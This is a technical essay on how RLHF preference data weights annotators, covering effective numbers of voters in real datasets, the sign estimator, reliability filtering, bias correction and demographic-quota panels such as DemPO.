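The equivalence therefore depends on how the model answers. A model that always gave the higher-scored response would raise Ana's total from 3.7 points to 4. Chloe, who values C at 2 and B at 1, would drop from 2.3 to 2. The equivalence also holds only for choices between two responses. When all three are available and the starting model favors none of them, the trained model at β = 1 answers B most often, while a random dictatorship would answer A most often. A real language model chooses among countless responses, usually after optimization that pushes it well beyond β = 1, so I think the lottery describes the reward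 model's compromise rather than the finished model's behavior.

The proof also requires that utilities be linear in one fixed set of features and that the mix of queries be the same in training as in deployment. Training must reach the minimum of a loss that has no penalty on large coefficients, because such a penalty shifts the result. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees become approximate if training changes the features, as fine-tuning a whole network does, and that developers may not know what queries users will send.

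### Whoever labels a subject decides it

The lottery for a query draws only from the people who labeled that query. Suppose all of Chloe's 100 comparisons concern medication, and nobody else labels a medication prompt. She supplies 10% of the dataset but wins every draw on medication. An audit that reported only the overall shares would list her as the least important of the three annotators.

Wojtowicz and colleagues call this more general case *voting by issues*, in which each query gets its own weighted vote with its own electorate. Strictly, the equality between training and the lottery holds for the total over all queries. It also holds for a single subject if the model has features specific to that subject. Otherwise, judgments about one subject affect the results for others, as in any reward model with shared parameters.

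Anthropic's early data collection came close to the extreme case. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that crowdworkers held their own conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. A prolific worker with a favorite topic therefore supplied both the questions about it and the judgments of the answers.

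Anthropic also divided the work by subject. The researchers regularly sent high-priority tasks to a "select" group of about 30 workers. A second group, drawn from the general pool of qualified workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), mostly received red-team tasks, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Red-team comparisons made up about 44,000 of the 162,000 in the three datasets. Each group therefore probably had quite different weights on harmlessness and helpfulness.

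A developer who knows who made each comparison can change these shares by reweighting. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in the linear model, choosing suitable shares on each query makes pooled training reproduce any weighted average of the individuals' preferences, including one that weights every annotator equally. Without annotator identifiers, a developer has only the shares that the labeling schedule happened to produce.

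### One ranking, many comparisons

In some annotation tasks, people rank several responses, and developers then split each ranking into pairs. K responses contain K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking four yields 6 comparisons and ranking nine yields 36. If the dataset lists these pairs without weighting them, someone who ranks nine responses casts six times as many votes as someone who ranks four, though each has completed one task.

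Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each complete 100 ranking tasks, but Ana's tasks have nine responses and the others' have four. Ana then supplies 3,600 comparisons, and Ben and Chloe supply 600 each, so Ana's weight is 75%.

The 36 comparisons also depend on one another. Once someone has placed P above Q and Q above R, the comparison of P with R adds nothing new. Nine responses can be ordered in only 362,880 ways, whereas 36 independent choices could come out in about 69 billion.

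This repetition caused a problem in OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which collected rankings of four to nine responses per prompt. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfit after a single pass because each of a prompt's K responses could appear in up to K − 1 separate updates. They then kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch element and divided the loss by the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2.

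With that division, a ranking of nine responses counts as much as a ranking of four, so each annotator's weight in the example above would go back to a third. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without the division, prompts with more ranked responses would contribute more to the total loss. InstructGPT's researchers say they wanted to avoid overfitting and save computation, so the fairer weighting seems to have been a by-product. The printed formula is slightly ambiguous, because it places the division outside the average over all comparisons even though K varies, but the description of the batches supports this reading.

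The training code determines whether a labeler's weight is their share of the pairs or their share of the ranking tasks, so an auditor who sees only the list of pairs cannot tell which it is.

Other formats also multiply votes. Picking a favorite out of K responses implies K − 1 comparisons, one against each of the others. A typical conversation in Anthropic's data contained about four comparisons. The researchers weighted every comparison equally, so a worker gained votes with each additional turn of a conversation.

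### The effective number of voters

A list of several hundred shares is hard to interpret. The effective number of voters condenses it into one figure:

effective number = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each contributor's weight. Ten equally weighted contributors give exactly 10. Shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give 1 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 2.17. After Ana's extra work, shares of 70%, 20% and 10% give 1.85.

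The formula comes from sampling theory. If voters are independent and equally variable, the average of N equally weighted votes has 1/N the variance of a single vote. A weighted average has Σw²/(Σw)² times the variance of a single vote, and the effective number is the N that makes these two averages equally variable. A dataset with an effective number of 2.17 therefore estimates the opinion of a wider population about as precisely as a poll of two people, however many comparisons it contains. More comparisons from Ana make the estimate of her own views more precise but provide no information about the other people she might represent.

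One contributor can control every outcome even when the effective number is well above 1. If developers train on majority verdicts counted by comparisons, Ana, who supplied 60% of them, decides every pair, although the effective number is still 2.17. The effective number can also differ sharply by subject. In the medication example, it is 1 for medication and 1.8 for everything else, because Ana and Ben split the remaining comparisons two to one.

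Developers rarely publish every contributor's share, but partial information can still set an upper limit on the effective number of contributors. Suppose k people supply a fraction s of the data. They add at least s²/k to the sum of squared weights, with the minimum reached when they contribute equally, and everyone else can only increase the sum. The effective number is the reciprocal of this sum, so it is at most k/s².

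### How concentrated real datasets are

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data when the researchers began picking workers for the select group. The effective number of contributors was therefore at most 20/0.64, or about 31, even if thousands of other people supplied the remaining fifth.

About half the workers in the select group came from MTurk and half from the freelancing platform Upwork. The MTurk half usually supplied 80 to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons, so an average MTurk worker had four to six times the weight of an average Upwork worker. The effective number for the group of 30 was therefore at most about 22 in a typical week. The payment scheme helped set these voting weights. Bai and colleagues explain that MTurk workers tended to take on more tasks, and that payment by the task encouraged quicker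 conversations, whereas Upwork made it easy to pay by the hour.

Filtering changed workers' weights again. Workers could indicate how strong each preference was, and the researchers dropped every comparison at the weakest level. Someone who often found two responses nearly equal therefore lost more comparisons than someone who always felt strongly. A worker's weight is their share of the comparisons left after filtering, which may differ from their share of the work.

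OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. They ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so the 33,000 prompts in the reward-model training set must have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The effective number of voters still can't exceed about 40. OpenAI also limited each customer to 200 prompts in the dataset, but this didn't restrict the contractors who ranked the responses.

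By contrast, over 13,500 volunteers helped build OpenAssistant's open dataset of conversations, which Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) describe in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. But a small number of power users supplied a significant proportion of the data, and points and leaderboards rewarded people for contributing more. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset probably over-represents the values and interests of its most engaged contributors. They also think some users may have entered data with automated tools.

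When several volunteers ranked the same set of replies, OpenAssistant merged their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, which builds a single ranking starting with the strongest majorities. A power user could therefore take part in many more votes than other people, but could not dominate any single vote by voting repeatedly. Power users may have had a larger advantage in writing, because volunteers also wrote the replies that others ranked.

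Evidence on more recent datasets is patchy. MultiPref, a public dataset, has 10,461 response pairs with four labels each, or 41,844 labels in all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, report 189 annotators, while Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, report 227, so the average annotator supplied either 221 or 184 labels. Individual contributions may have varied widely. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) split MultiPref by date and found only 80 annotators with at least 50 labels in the earlier part and at least 10 in the later part. This suggests that many people contributed little, though some may have been excluded only because they did all their work on one side of the cutoff.

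MultiPref also fixes the weights of two groups. According to *Whose Gold?*, every pair has two labels from crowdworkers and two from screened experts, so each group has half the weight regardless of its size. If there were half as many experts as crowdworkers, the average expert would have twice the average crowdworker's weight.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 annotators, who labeled 75 examples each on average, according to *Diverging Preferences*. That average is consistent with an effective number of annotators of 1,000 if everyone did the same amount, or of 31 if 20 people did 80% of the work. The original release also excluded examples with high disagreement, which probably removed a larger share of frequent dissenters' labels than of other people's.

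The best-documented recent case is the Community Alignment dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries. The median number of comparisons per annotator was 67 and the mean was 65. If a few annotators had supplied much of the data, the mean would be far above the median, so there is no sign of the concentration seen in the earlier projects.

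The paper's figures also give a lower limit for the effective number, which can never be less than the total divided by the largest individual contribution. The median annotator had 26 conversations, so the busier half had at least 47,000 between them. Dividing that by the busiest annotator's 249 gives an effective number, counted by conversations, of at least 188, and it is probably much higher.

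| Dataset | Contributors | Effective number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2022, before selection | About 20 supplied 80% | At most 31 |
| Anthropic 2022, select group, typical week | About 30 | At most about 22 |
| InstructGPT | About 40 | At most about 40 |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 | Unknown, but well below 13,500 |
| MultiPref | 189 or 227 | At most 189 or 227 |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | At most about 1,000 |
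| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Between 188 and 3,603 |

These figures are for whole datasets, and usually far fewer people judge the responses to a single prompt. Community Alignment is again unusual, because at least 10 people judged the same responses in over 2,582 of its prompt-response sets. If each of them judged a set once, nobody has more than a tenth of the weight on it.

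## Weight by annotator: equal shares, reliability and strength of preference

Where comparisons carry annotator identifiers, the simplest alternative to volume weights is to weight everyone equally. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, do this by dividing each annotator's total loss by that annotator's number of comparisons:

loss = (1/n) × Σ over annotators i of [total loss on i's comparisons / N(i)]

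Here n is the number of annotators and N(i) is the number of comparisons annotator i made. The loss on each comparison can be the Bradley-Terry loss or DPO's. Each of Chloe's 100 comparisons now counts six times as much as each of Ana's 600. Training code can get the same effect by picking an annotator at random and then one of that annotator's comparisons. Sana and colleagues call this weighting "one person, one voice" and multiply it by a second weight that adjusts for demographic quotas.

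| Response | Borda score, by volume | Borda score, equal weights | Contests won, by volume | Contests won, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.33 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

With equal weights, B wins under both Borda and majority rule, and A drops to last place because two of the three annotators rank it last.

The division gives each person an equal share of the total loss, but their shares on a single subject can still be very unequal. Suppose Chloe labels only medication prompts, while Ana and Ben each spread their work evenly over ten subjects including medication. Chloe then has 83% of the weight on medication and none on the other subjects. A developer who wants equal shares on every subject has to do the division separately within each one.

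### The cost in noise

Equal weighting makes the result noisier, because it relies heavily on people who gave few answers. The formula for the effective number of voters also works for comparisons. If each of annotator i's comparisons has a weight of 1/N(i), the effective number of comparisons is

n² / Σ (1/N(i))

In the running example, the effective number of comparisons is 600, so equal weighting loses as much precision as discarding 400 of the 1,000 comparisons. But it raises the effective number of voters from 2.17 to 3. If Chloe had made only 5 comparisons, equal weighting would make the dataset's 905 comparisons about as precise as 44, because a third of the result would depend on her five answers.

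If the annotators are a sample from a larger population, standard statistics offers a compromise. The least noisy estimate of the population's average preference gives annotator i a weight proportional to

1 / (d + v/N(i))

where d measures how much people differ from one another and v how much one person's answers vary from one occasion to the next. If people hardly differ, the weights approach volume weights. If they differ a lot, the weights approach equality. With d = 0.05 and v = 0.2, Chloe's five comparisons would earn her 22% of the weight, compared with 33% under equal weighting and less than 1% by volume.

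This is reasonable for a poll, but less so if the annotators have authority in Coyne's sense, since it would give Chloe's vote less weight because she had less time to work. In that case, it is better to collect more comparisons from her.

### Why strong preferences count for less

Even with equal weights, the standard loss does not respond to everyone's preferences in the same way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show this for people whose utilities are weighted sums of the same features. Let c be one person's coefficients, θ the coefficients that training finds, and α the difference between two responses' features. Training stops when predicted wins match actual wins:

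average of σ(α·θ) α = average over people of σ(α·c) α

Now suppose that α follows a Gaussian distribution centered on zero. A standard result called Stein's lemma says that the average of g(α) α then equals the covariance matrix of α times the average gradient of g. The gradient of σ(α·c) is σ′(α·c) c, where σ′ is the slope of σ. Applying the lemma to both sides and cancelling the covariance matrix gives

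(a positive number) × θ = average over people of w(c) c

where w(c) is the average of σ′(α·c) over all pairs. The trained model's coefficients therefore point in the direction of a weighted average of everyone's coefficients. The slope σ′ equals p(1 − p), where p is the person's chance of choosing the first response, and this is also the variance of that choice. It is 0.25 for someone who is flipping a coin, 0.09 for someone who picks one response 90% of the time, and 0.01 at 99%. The loss thus weights people by how variable their choices are, and those with strong, consistent preferences get the lowest weights.

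Under the loss, people with stronger preferences still have more influence on the result, up to a ceiling. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that it ends up ignoring the people who care most. A person's influence is their weight times the size of their coefficients. With standardized features, this product is 0.21 for someone whose preferences have strength 1 and 0.39 for someone whose preferences are ten times as strong, and it levels off near 0.40. Under average utility, the second person would have ten times as much influence as the first.

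The ceiling can lead training to favor an option that lowers average utility. Suppose that, compared with the status quo, 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 10. The average change in utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so the option is worse by that standard. Because choices are noisy, people who gain 1 choose the option 73% of the time, while people who lose 10 almost never do. About 51% of all choices (0.7 × 73%) favor the option, so training gives it the higher score. Training would still favor it if the minority lost 1,000, because they already reject it nearly every time.

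The same mechanism can help options that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, one person strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium-length ones:

| Summary | First person | Second person | Third person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
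| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average, but it wins about 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so it comes first under Borda.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a count of mistakes, meaning comparisons in which the scores rank the rejected response above the chosen one. In practice they use a smooth version of this count and make it steeper as training goes on. The smooth version is the Soft Kemeny loss from *Differential Voting*, up to a constant. If every response has its own free score, the sign estimator therefore implements the Kemeny rule, although they present it as a way to recover average utility.

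The majority of noisy choices always agrees with the average-utility ranking if individual differences are symmetric. Symmetric here means that for every person who values one response over another by some amount more than average, somebody else values it by the same amount less than average. If the two responses have equal average utility, these deviations cancel and exactly half of all choices favor each one. If the first has the higher average, more than half favor it.

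Symmetry alone does not ensure that the standard loss recovers the population's average preferences. In a counterexample from the paper, half the population values two features at 2 and −1, and the other half values them at 0 and 1. The second feature's average value is zero. But the people who like it have weaker preferences than the people who dislike it, so their choices vary more and the loss gives them more weight. By the formula above, the second feature's coefficient is nearly a quarter of the first's.

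In the example where 30% of people lose 10, 51% of choices still favor the option, and the sign estimator picks it too. That population is far from symmetric. The symmetry assumption therefore excludes the case most people would worry about, a small minority with a lot to lose.

The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people, based on survey interviews with real Americans. GPT-4o-mini received a summary of each person's answers and estimated how likely that person was to prefer one response to another, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted coefficients to each simulated person and treated the average of these coefficients as the right answer. The coefficients from the standard loss were 63 degrees away from this average, compared with 41 to 42 degrees for the sign estimator. The share of pairs on which the trained scores disagreed with average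 utility fell from about 12% with the standard loss to 8% with the sign estimator. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between people by a factor of twelve, the shares were 18% and 11%.

The experiment didn't impose symmetry on the simulated people, so the improvement doesn't depend on symmetry holding exactly. But an error of 41 degrees is still large, and the preferences came from a language model playing characters. The theoretical error bound also shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as many, while a typical estimator would need four times as many.

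Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, recover the average-utility ranking from anonymous comparisons, so researchers are looking at other kinds of data. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses how long people take to decide, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies repeated comparisons without assuming symmetry.

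### Should strength of preference count?

All of this treats average utility as the goal. The usual justification is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi proved, roughly, that if individuals and society both have consistent preferences over gambles, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. Someone with ten times as much at stake should then have ten times the weight.

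Shirali and colleagues add an argument from measurement. Comparisons reveal only differences in a person's utility, so adding a constant to all of one person's utilities changes nothing observable. They show that only a weighted sum of utilities gives a ranking that never depends on those constants. This rules out maximizing the welfare of the worst-off person, for example. In their view, unequal weights would need a strong justification, which leaves the plain average. But the argument concerns only what comparisons can reveal, so somebody who cares most about the worst-off could reasonably respond by collecting better information about welfare.

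The weak point in both arguments is the unit of utility. In the Bradley-Terry model, a utility difference only measures how often a person makes the same choice, so the model treats consistency as strength of preference. A careful annotator with a mild preference could produce the same data as a hurried annotator with a strong one. Harsanyi's theorem needs utilities that can be meaningfully compared between people, and the consistency of an annotator's clicks is a poor substitute for them.

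Comparisons from perfectly consistent annotators, such as the three in the running example, don't show how strong their preferences are. Suppose each annotator gets 2 points from their favorite response, 1 from their second and none from their last. B then totals 4, C totals 3 and A totals 2. If Ana got 6 points from A instead of 2, A would have the highest total, but every comparison in the dataset would stay the same.

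Equal weighting with a rule that ignores strength of preference is a defensible default for ordinary questions of taste. The argument for counting strength is better when a wrong answer would seriously harm a minority. In those cases, a developer would learn more by asking people directly what is at stake for them than by making any change to the loss.

### Reliability as agreement with oneself

A developer may also want to give less weight to annotators whose answers seem unreliable, for example because they contradict themselves. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe an annotator who saw the same exchange three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, a user says "Hello" and the model offers help. Another annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety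 systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for this before aggregating ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what happens if a developer drops the inconsistent annotators. They used ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. For each annotator, they measured how much ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation among randomly chosen prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings were no more alike within a theme than across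 all prompts.

The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. They then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and recorded whether the majority rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the result for 18.6% of prompts.

The paper's appendix suggests a smaller number. Using only the consistent half of the annotators flipped 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and using only the inconsistent half flipped 11. Together that makes 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure probably combines the two. Some of the flips may also be chance, since dropping any half of the annotators would flip a few prompts close to the threshold.

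The measure is also questionable because Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from harmless to dangerous within each theme. An annotator who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones can therefore look less consistent than one who condemns everything on a theme. That could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

Showing people the same item twice is a cleaner test of reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that this would add 5 to 10% to the cost. It still penalizes people who are nearly indifferent, since they may honestly answer differently the second time. The standard loss tends to favor people whose choices vary, and lowering their weight partly offsets this, which moves the result towards average utility and away from one person,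 one vote.

### Reliability as agreement with others

Many methods define a reliable annotator as one who agrees with the other annotators. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each comparison has a hidden true answer. Their method estimates those answers, checks how often each annotator matches them, re-estimates the answers with more weight on the annotators who matched more often, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It drops comparisons that end in ties and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree.

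If each annotator in the running example gets one vote, the majority prefers B to A, B to C, and C to A. Ben agrees with the majority on all three pairs, Chloe on two and Ana on one. Ana therefore looks the least reliable, although she has never contradicted herself. If each comparison counts as a vote instead, Ana agrees with the majority on every pair and Chloe on none. Who counts as unreliable depends on who else is in the pool and how many comparisons they made.

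On MultiPref, Huang and colleagues' method raised the share of comparisons classified as ties from 12% to 29%. Training on the remaining comparisons improved one model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. A second model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, although that model improved on another benchmark. The gains suggest that contested comparisons include some noise. The benchmarks measure average performance against a reference model, so they can't show whether the method also removed a minority's preferences.

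Most of the annotators with the lowest reliability scores on MultiPref had labeled very few items, and the researchers attributed the low scores to this lack of data. Weighting by reliability may therefore further reduce the influence of people who already have less under volume weighting.

### Noise removal or disenfranchisement

The case for filtering is strong when annotators are clicking at random. If a fraction f of the weight comes from random clicks, spread evenly over all pairs, a true vote share of p shows up in the data as

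(1 − f) × p + f/2

With f = 20%, a share of 60% becomes 58% and a share of 90% becomes 82%. The reward model then underestimates how much better the winning responses are, and the developer pays for useless labels. Removing these labels excludes nobody's opinion, because the clicks didn't express one.

But the formula also shows that noise of this kind cannot change the Borda order or the winner of any head-to-head contest, apart from chance errors in small samples. If a filter changes the verdict in a large dataset, it must have removed something that leaned in one direction. This could be a shared error, such as a habit of choosing whichever response appears first, or a point of view. The inconsistent half of the PluriHarms annotators was more permissive, and Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the result. A permissive annotator would see the same filter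 as a way to remove permissive voters.

Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful, while more educated, male or liberal annotators rated them as less harmful. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, but they suggest that strictness depends partly on outlook. Ghafouri and colleagues, however, found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in annotators' inconsistency. Their filter would therefore probably not exclude a particular demographic group, though it would leave a stricter pool of annotators. They also note that nobody has yet shown that filtering this way produces a better reward model.

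Coyne considers agreement a sensible test of quality for annotators who extend the designers' judgment or report facts, but not for those who represent a population or have authority, since people with different values ought to disagree. Selecting annotators for agreement with the designers and then using them to represent a community would be self-defeating. A repeated-item test is easier to defend in these cases because it doesn't depend on which side anyone takes. A developer who filters annotators this way should still publish the results with and without the filter.

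### Correcting a bias without dropping the annotator

Filtering also fails when everyone makes the same error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' judgments in the same direction. Annotators would still agree, so agreement checks would not detect the error. No data support this hypothesis yet, but annotators' shared preference for long answers raises the same problem.

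Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, keep every annotator and try to subtract a specific bias. The developer first names an attribute that shouldn't affect the result, such as length. Each annotator k then gets a bias parameter b(k), and the model of their choices becomes

P(k prefers y to y′) = σ(r(y) + b(k) × g(y) − r(y′) − b(k) × g(y′))

where g is 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Ben has a bias of 1 towards long answers. If he compares a long and a short answer of equal quality, he picks the long one 73% of the time, and the model attributes this to his bias instead of to quality. His vote for a long answer therefore teaches the model less than usual, and his vote for a short one teaches it more. Comparisons between two long answers or two short ones count as before.

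The votes show how biased annotators are relative to one another, but not how biased they are as a group. Raising everyone's b(k) by 1 and lowering the reward for every long answer by 1 would not change any predicted choice. The votes therefore cannot show whether long answers are better or everyone overrates them, so the developer has to decide. By default, the method keeps long answers about as common as they were in the starting model, but the developer can choose a different target.

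In one experiment, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to responses and simulated 60 annotators who favored names associated with certain groups. Ordinary DPO turned an even split between names into a 96% preference for the favored names, and BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of that shift. On MultiPref, which uses real annotators, BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length that DPO added, with no loss in judged quality.

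This is a much smaller intrusion than removing a person, because an annotator's opinions on everything else still count, but it does overrule part of the vote. Someone may want longer answers because they are learning a subject, or shorter ones because they read on a phone, and the method would treat both preferences as bias. Correcting for names that signal race or gender is easy to justify, but to correct for length or formatting, a developer needs a reason from outside the votes to think that annotators are making a mistake.

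## Weight by population: quotas, proportional shares and protected minorities

Giving every annotator equal weight is fair to the people in the pool, but the pool may be very different from the public that will use the model. To represent a particular public, a developer has to choose the weights deliberately. Some methods set weights according to population figures or the number of people who hold each opinion. Others ignore group size and give more weight to whoever the model serves worst.

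### The quota lottery

Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), from Sana and colleagues, borrows its selection method from citizens' assemblies, which choose ordinary people by lottery within demographic quotas. The developer names a target public and sets a panel size and quotas. A program then finds panels that meet every quota and gives each one a probability of being chosen. The lottery, called LEXIMIN, makes the smallest selection probability of any annotator as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

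People from groups that are scarce in the pool have a high chance of being selected. Suppose a panel has 145 seats, and a group that makes up 10% of the public has only 20 annotators. About 14 of them must serve, so each has a 70% chance. If another group makes up 60% of the public and has 1,000 annotators, about 87 must serve, so each has a chance of just under 9%.

Developers can use the lottery in two ways. A *hard panel* is a single draw: training uses only the comparisons of the people selected, and each person counts equally. A *soft panel* keeps everyone and weights each annotator by their selection probability π(i):

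hard panel loss = (1/k) × Σ over panel members i of L(i)

soft panel loss = (1/k) × Σ over all annotators i of π(i) × L(i)

Here k is the number of seats, and L(i) is the average loss on annotator i's comparisons. The hard panel loss, averaged over the lottery's draws, equals the soft panel loss because L(i) enters the sum in a fraction π(i) of the draws.

The two losses match on average, but the trained models may differ. Suppose Ana is from the north, Ben and Chloe are from the south, and half of the target public is northern. A panel of two must contain Ana and one of the others, so the soft weights are 50%, 25% and 25%. With these weights, B wins with a Borda score of 0.63, against 0.50 for A and 0.38 for C. A hard panel of Ana and Ben also elects B. But a hard panel of Ana and Chloe, who disagree about every pair, produces a three-way tie, so the model learns no preference among the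 three options.

DemPO changes the electorate but not the counting method. With DPO, the target rule is still the Borda count, now with quota weights. Someone has to choose the public, the attributes that define it, the panel size and the tolerance for missing a quota. Each quota applies to only one attribute, so a panel of young men and old women could satisfy quotas for both age and sex without including any young women.

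### Did the panel make the model more representative?

Sana and colleagues tested DemPO on PRISM, a dataset that records annotators' demographics. After processing, it had 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people. The team set quotas for US adults on seven attributes, including religion, education and age, and allowed each quota to be off by a tenth. The largest panel that met these quotas had 145 people, who supplied 5,737 comparisons.

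They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the full pool, the hard panel, the soft panel, and a subset of 230 people that PRISM marks as representative of the United States. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on a constitution drawn up with public input, then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed it. These are the results for the largest model:

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
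|---|---|---|
| Soft panel against full pool | 52.0% | 50.6–53.4% |
| Hard panel against full pool | 61.8% | 60.2–63.4% |
| Hard panel against PRISM's US subset | 57.6% | 56.1–59.2% |

The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes, and the soft panel's lead over the full pool grew with size. Sana and colleagues conclude that enforcing demographic representativeness brings a model closer to the values of a representative public, but the experiment is weak evidence for this.

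The soft panel applies the quota weights and divides each annotator's loss by their number of comparisons, while full-pool training does neither. Either change could explain the gain of two percentage points over an even split. Training on the full pool with the division but without quotas would have separated their effects.

The hard panel's lead is harder to attribute to representation. The soft panel has the same target and at least as many effective voters, because no selection probability exceeds 1. It should therefore represent the public at least as well as a typical hard panel, yet its gain was about a sixth as large. Repetition is another possible explanation. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so each comparison was used about 20 times on average for the hard panel and twice for the full pool. Sana and colleagues also retrained the hard-panel model for fewer steps,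 to match how far the full-pool model's parameters had moved, and the order of the results stayed the same. But the retrained model still made about 12 passes over a small dataset. A panel of 145 people drawn without quotas would have been a better control.

They also drew only one hard panel, so the intervals cover uncertainty from the questions and the judge's rankings, but not from which panel happened to be drawn.

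It is also questionable whether the panel counts as American. Only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US study group, and another 27 came from the UK. The others filled American quotas for age, religion or education while living elsewhere. The panel still scored higher than PRISM's US subset on a test based on a constitution written by Americans, which suggests that scores on the test depend on something besides American values.

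The judge was also a model, GPT-5.2. It ranked each set of answers five times in shuffled order, and its rankings mostly agreed, but no human panel checked whether Americans would have ranked the answers the same way. DemPO is a transparent way to set weights, and developers can justify using it on grounds of fairness without this experiment, but it is still unknown whether it makes a model's behavior more representative.

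### Proportional shares without demographic labels

Most datasets contain no demographics. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead groups people by the response they rank first. Its main axiom, *population-proportional alignment*, requires each group's favorite to appear with a frequency of at least α times the group's share of the population. If α is 0.9, the favorite of a group with 30% of the population must appear at least 27% of the time. A second axiom limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

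Random dictatorship satisfies the first axiom perfectly, but pooled comparisons do not reveal how many people rank each response first. They do set an upper limit. People who rank A first choose it in every comparison, so their share of the population cannot exceed A's vote share in its worst head-to-head contest. The method of Kim and colleagues gives each response a probability proportional to this limit. In the running example, weighted by volume:

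| Response | Weight of those who rank it first | Worst head-to-head share | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The limits add up to 1.1, so every group gets at least 1/1.1, or 91%, of its share. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the pooled data without knowing who made any comparison.

However, the "population" here consists of comparisons, so Ana counts as 60% of it because she contributed the most. If each person had equal weight, the same rule would give B 50% and the other two 25% each. The method preserves the proportions in the data, so a developer who wants proportionality to people or to a public has to set the weights first.

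The guarantee also weakens as the number of responses grows. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee an α above 2/M in every case, where M is the number of responses. With 1,000 responses, this limit is 0.2%. The guarantee can be much stronger when most responses lose heavily to some other response, as C does to B.

For a language model, someone also has to decide when two differently worded answers count as one response. Suppose the pool contains a near-copy of A, and people split evenly between the two versions. Each version's worst share is then 50%, and together they get 67% of the probability, up from 55% for A alone.

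A rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner can't be proportional, because it leaves every other group's favorite with nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter that controls how sharply the model concentrates on responses with high limits. When the parameter is zero, the rule is the proportional one above. As the parameter grows, the rule approaches the *minimax* rule, which always picks the response with the best worst-case share (A in the example). Whoever sets the parameter decides how far the majority can crowd out other groups.

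In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, the proportional rule had an α of 0.49, and its picks won 60% of comparisons against random movies. The standard method and Nash learning won about 78%, but their α was zero. A rule that sometimes serves minorities should have a lower win rate, because the win rate measures average popularity.

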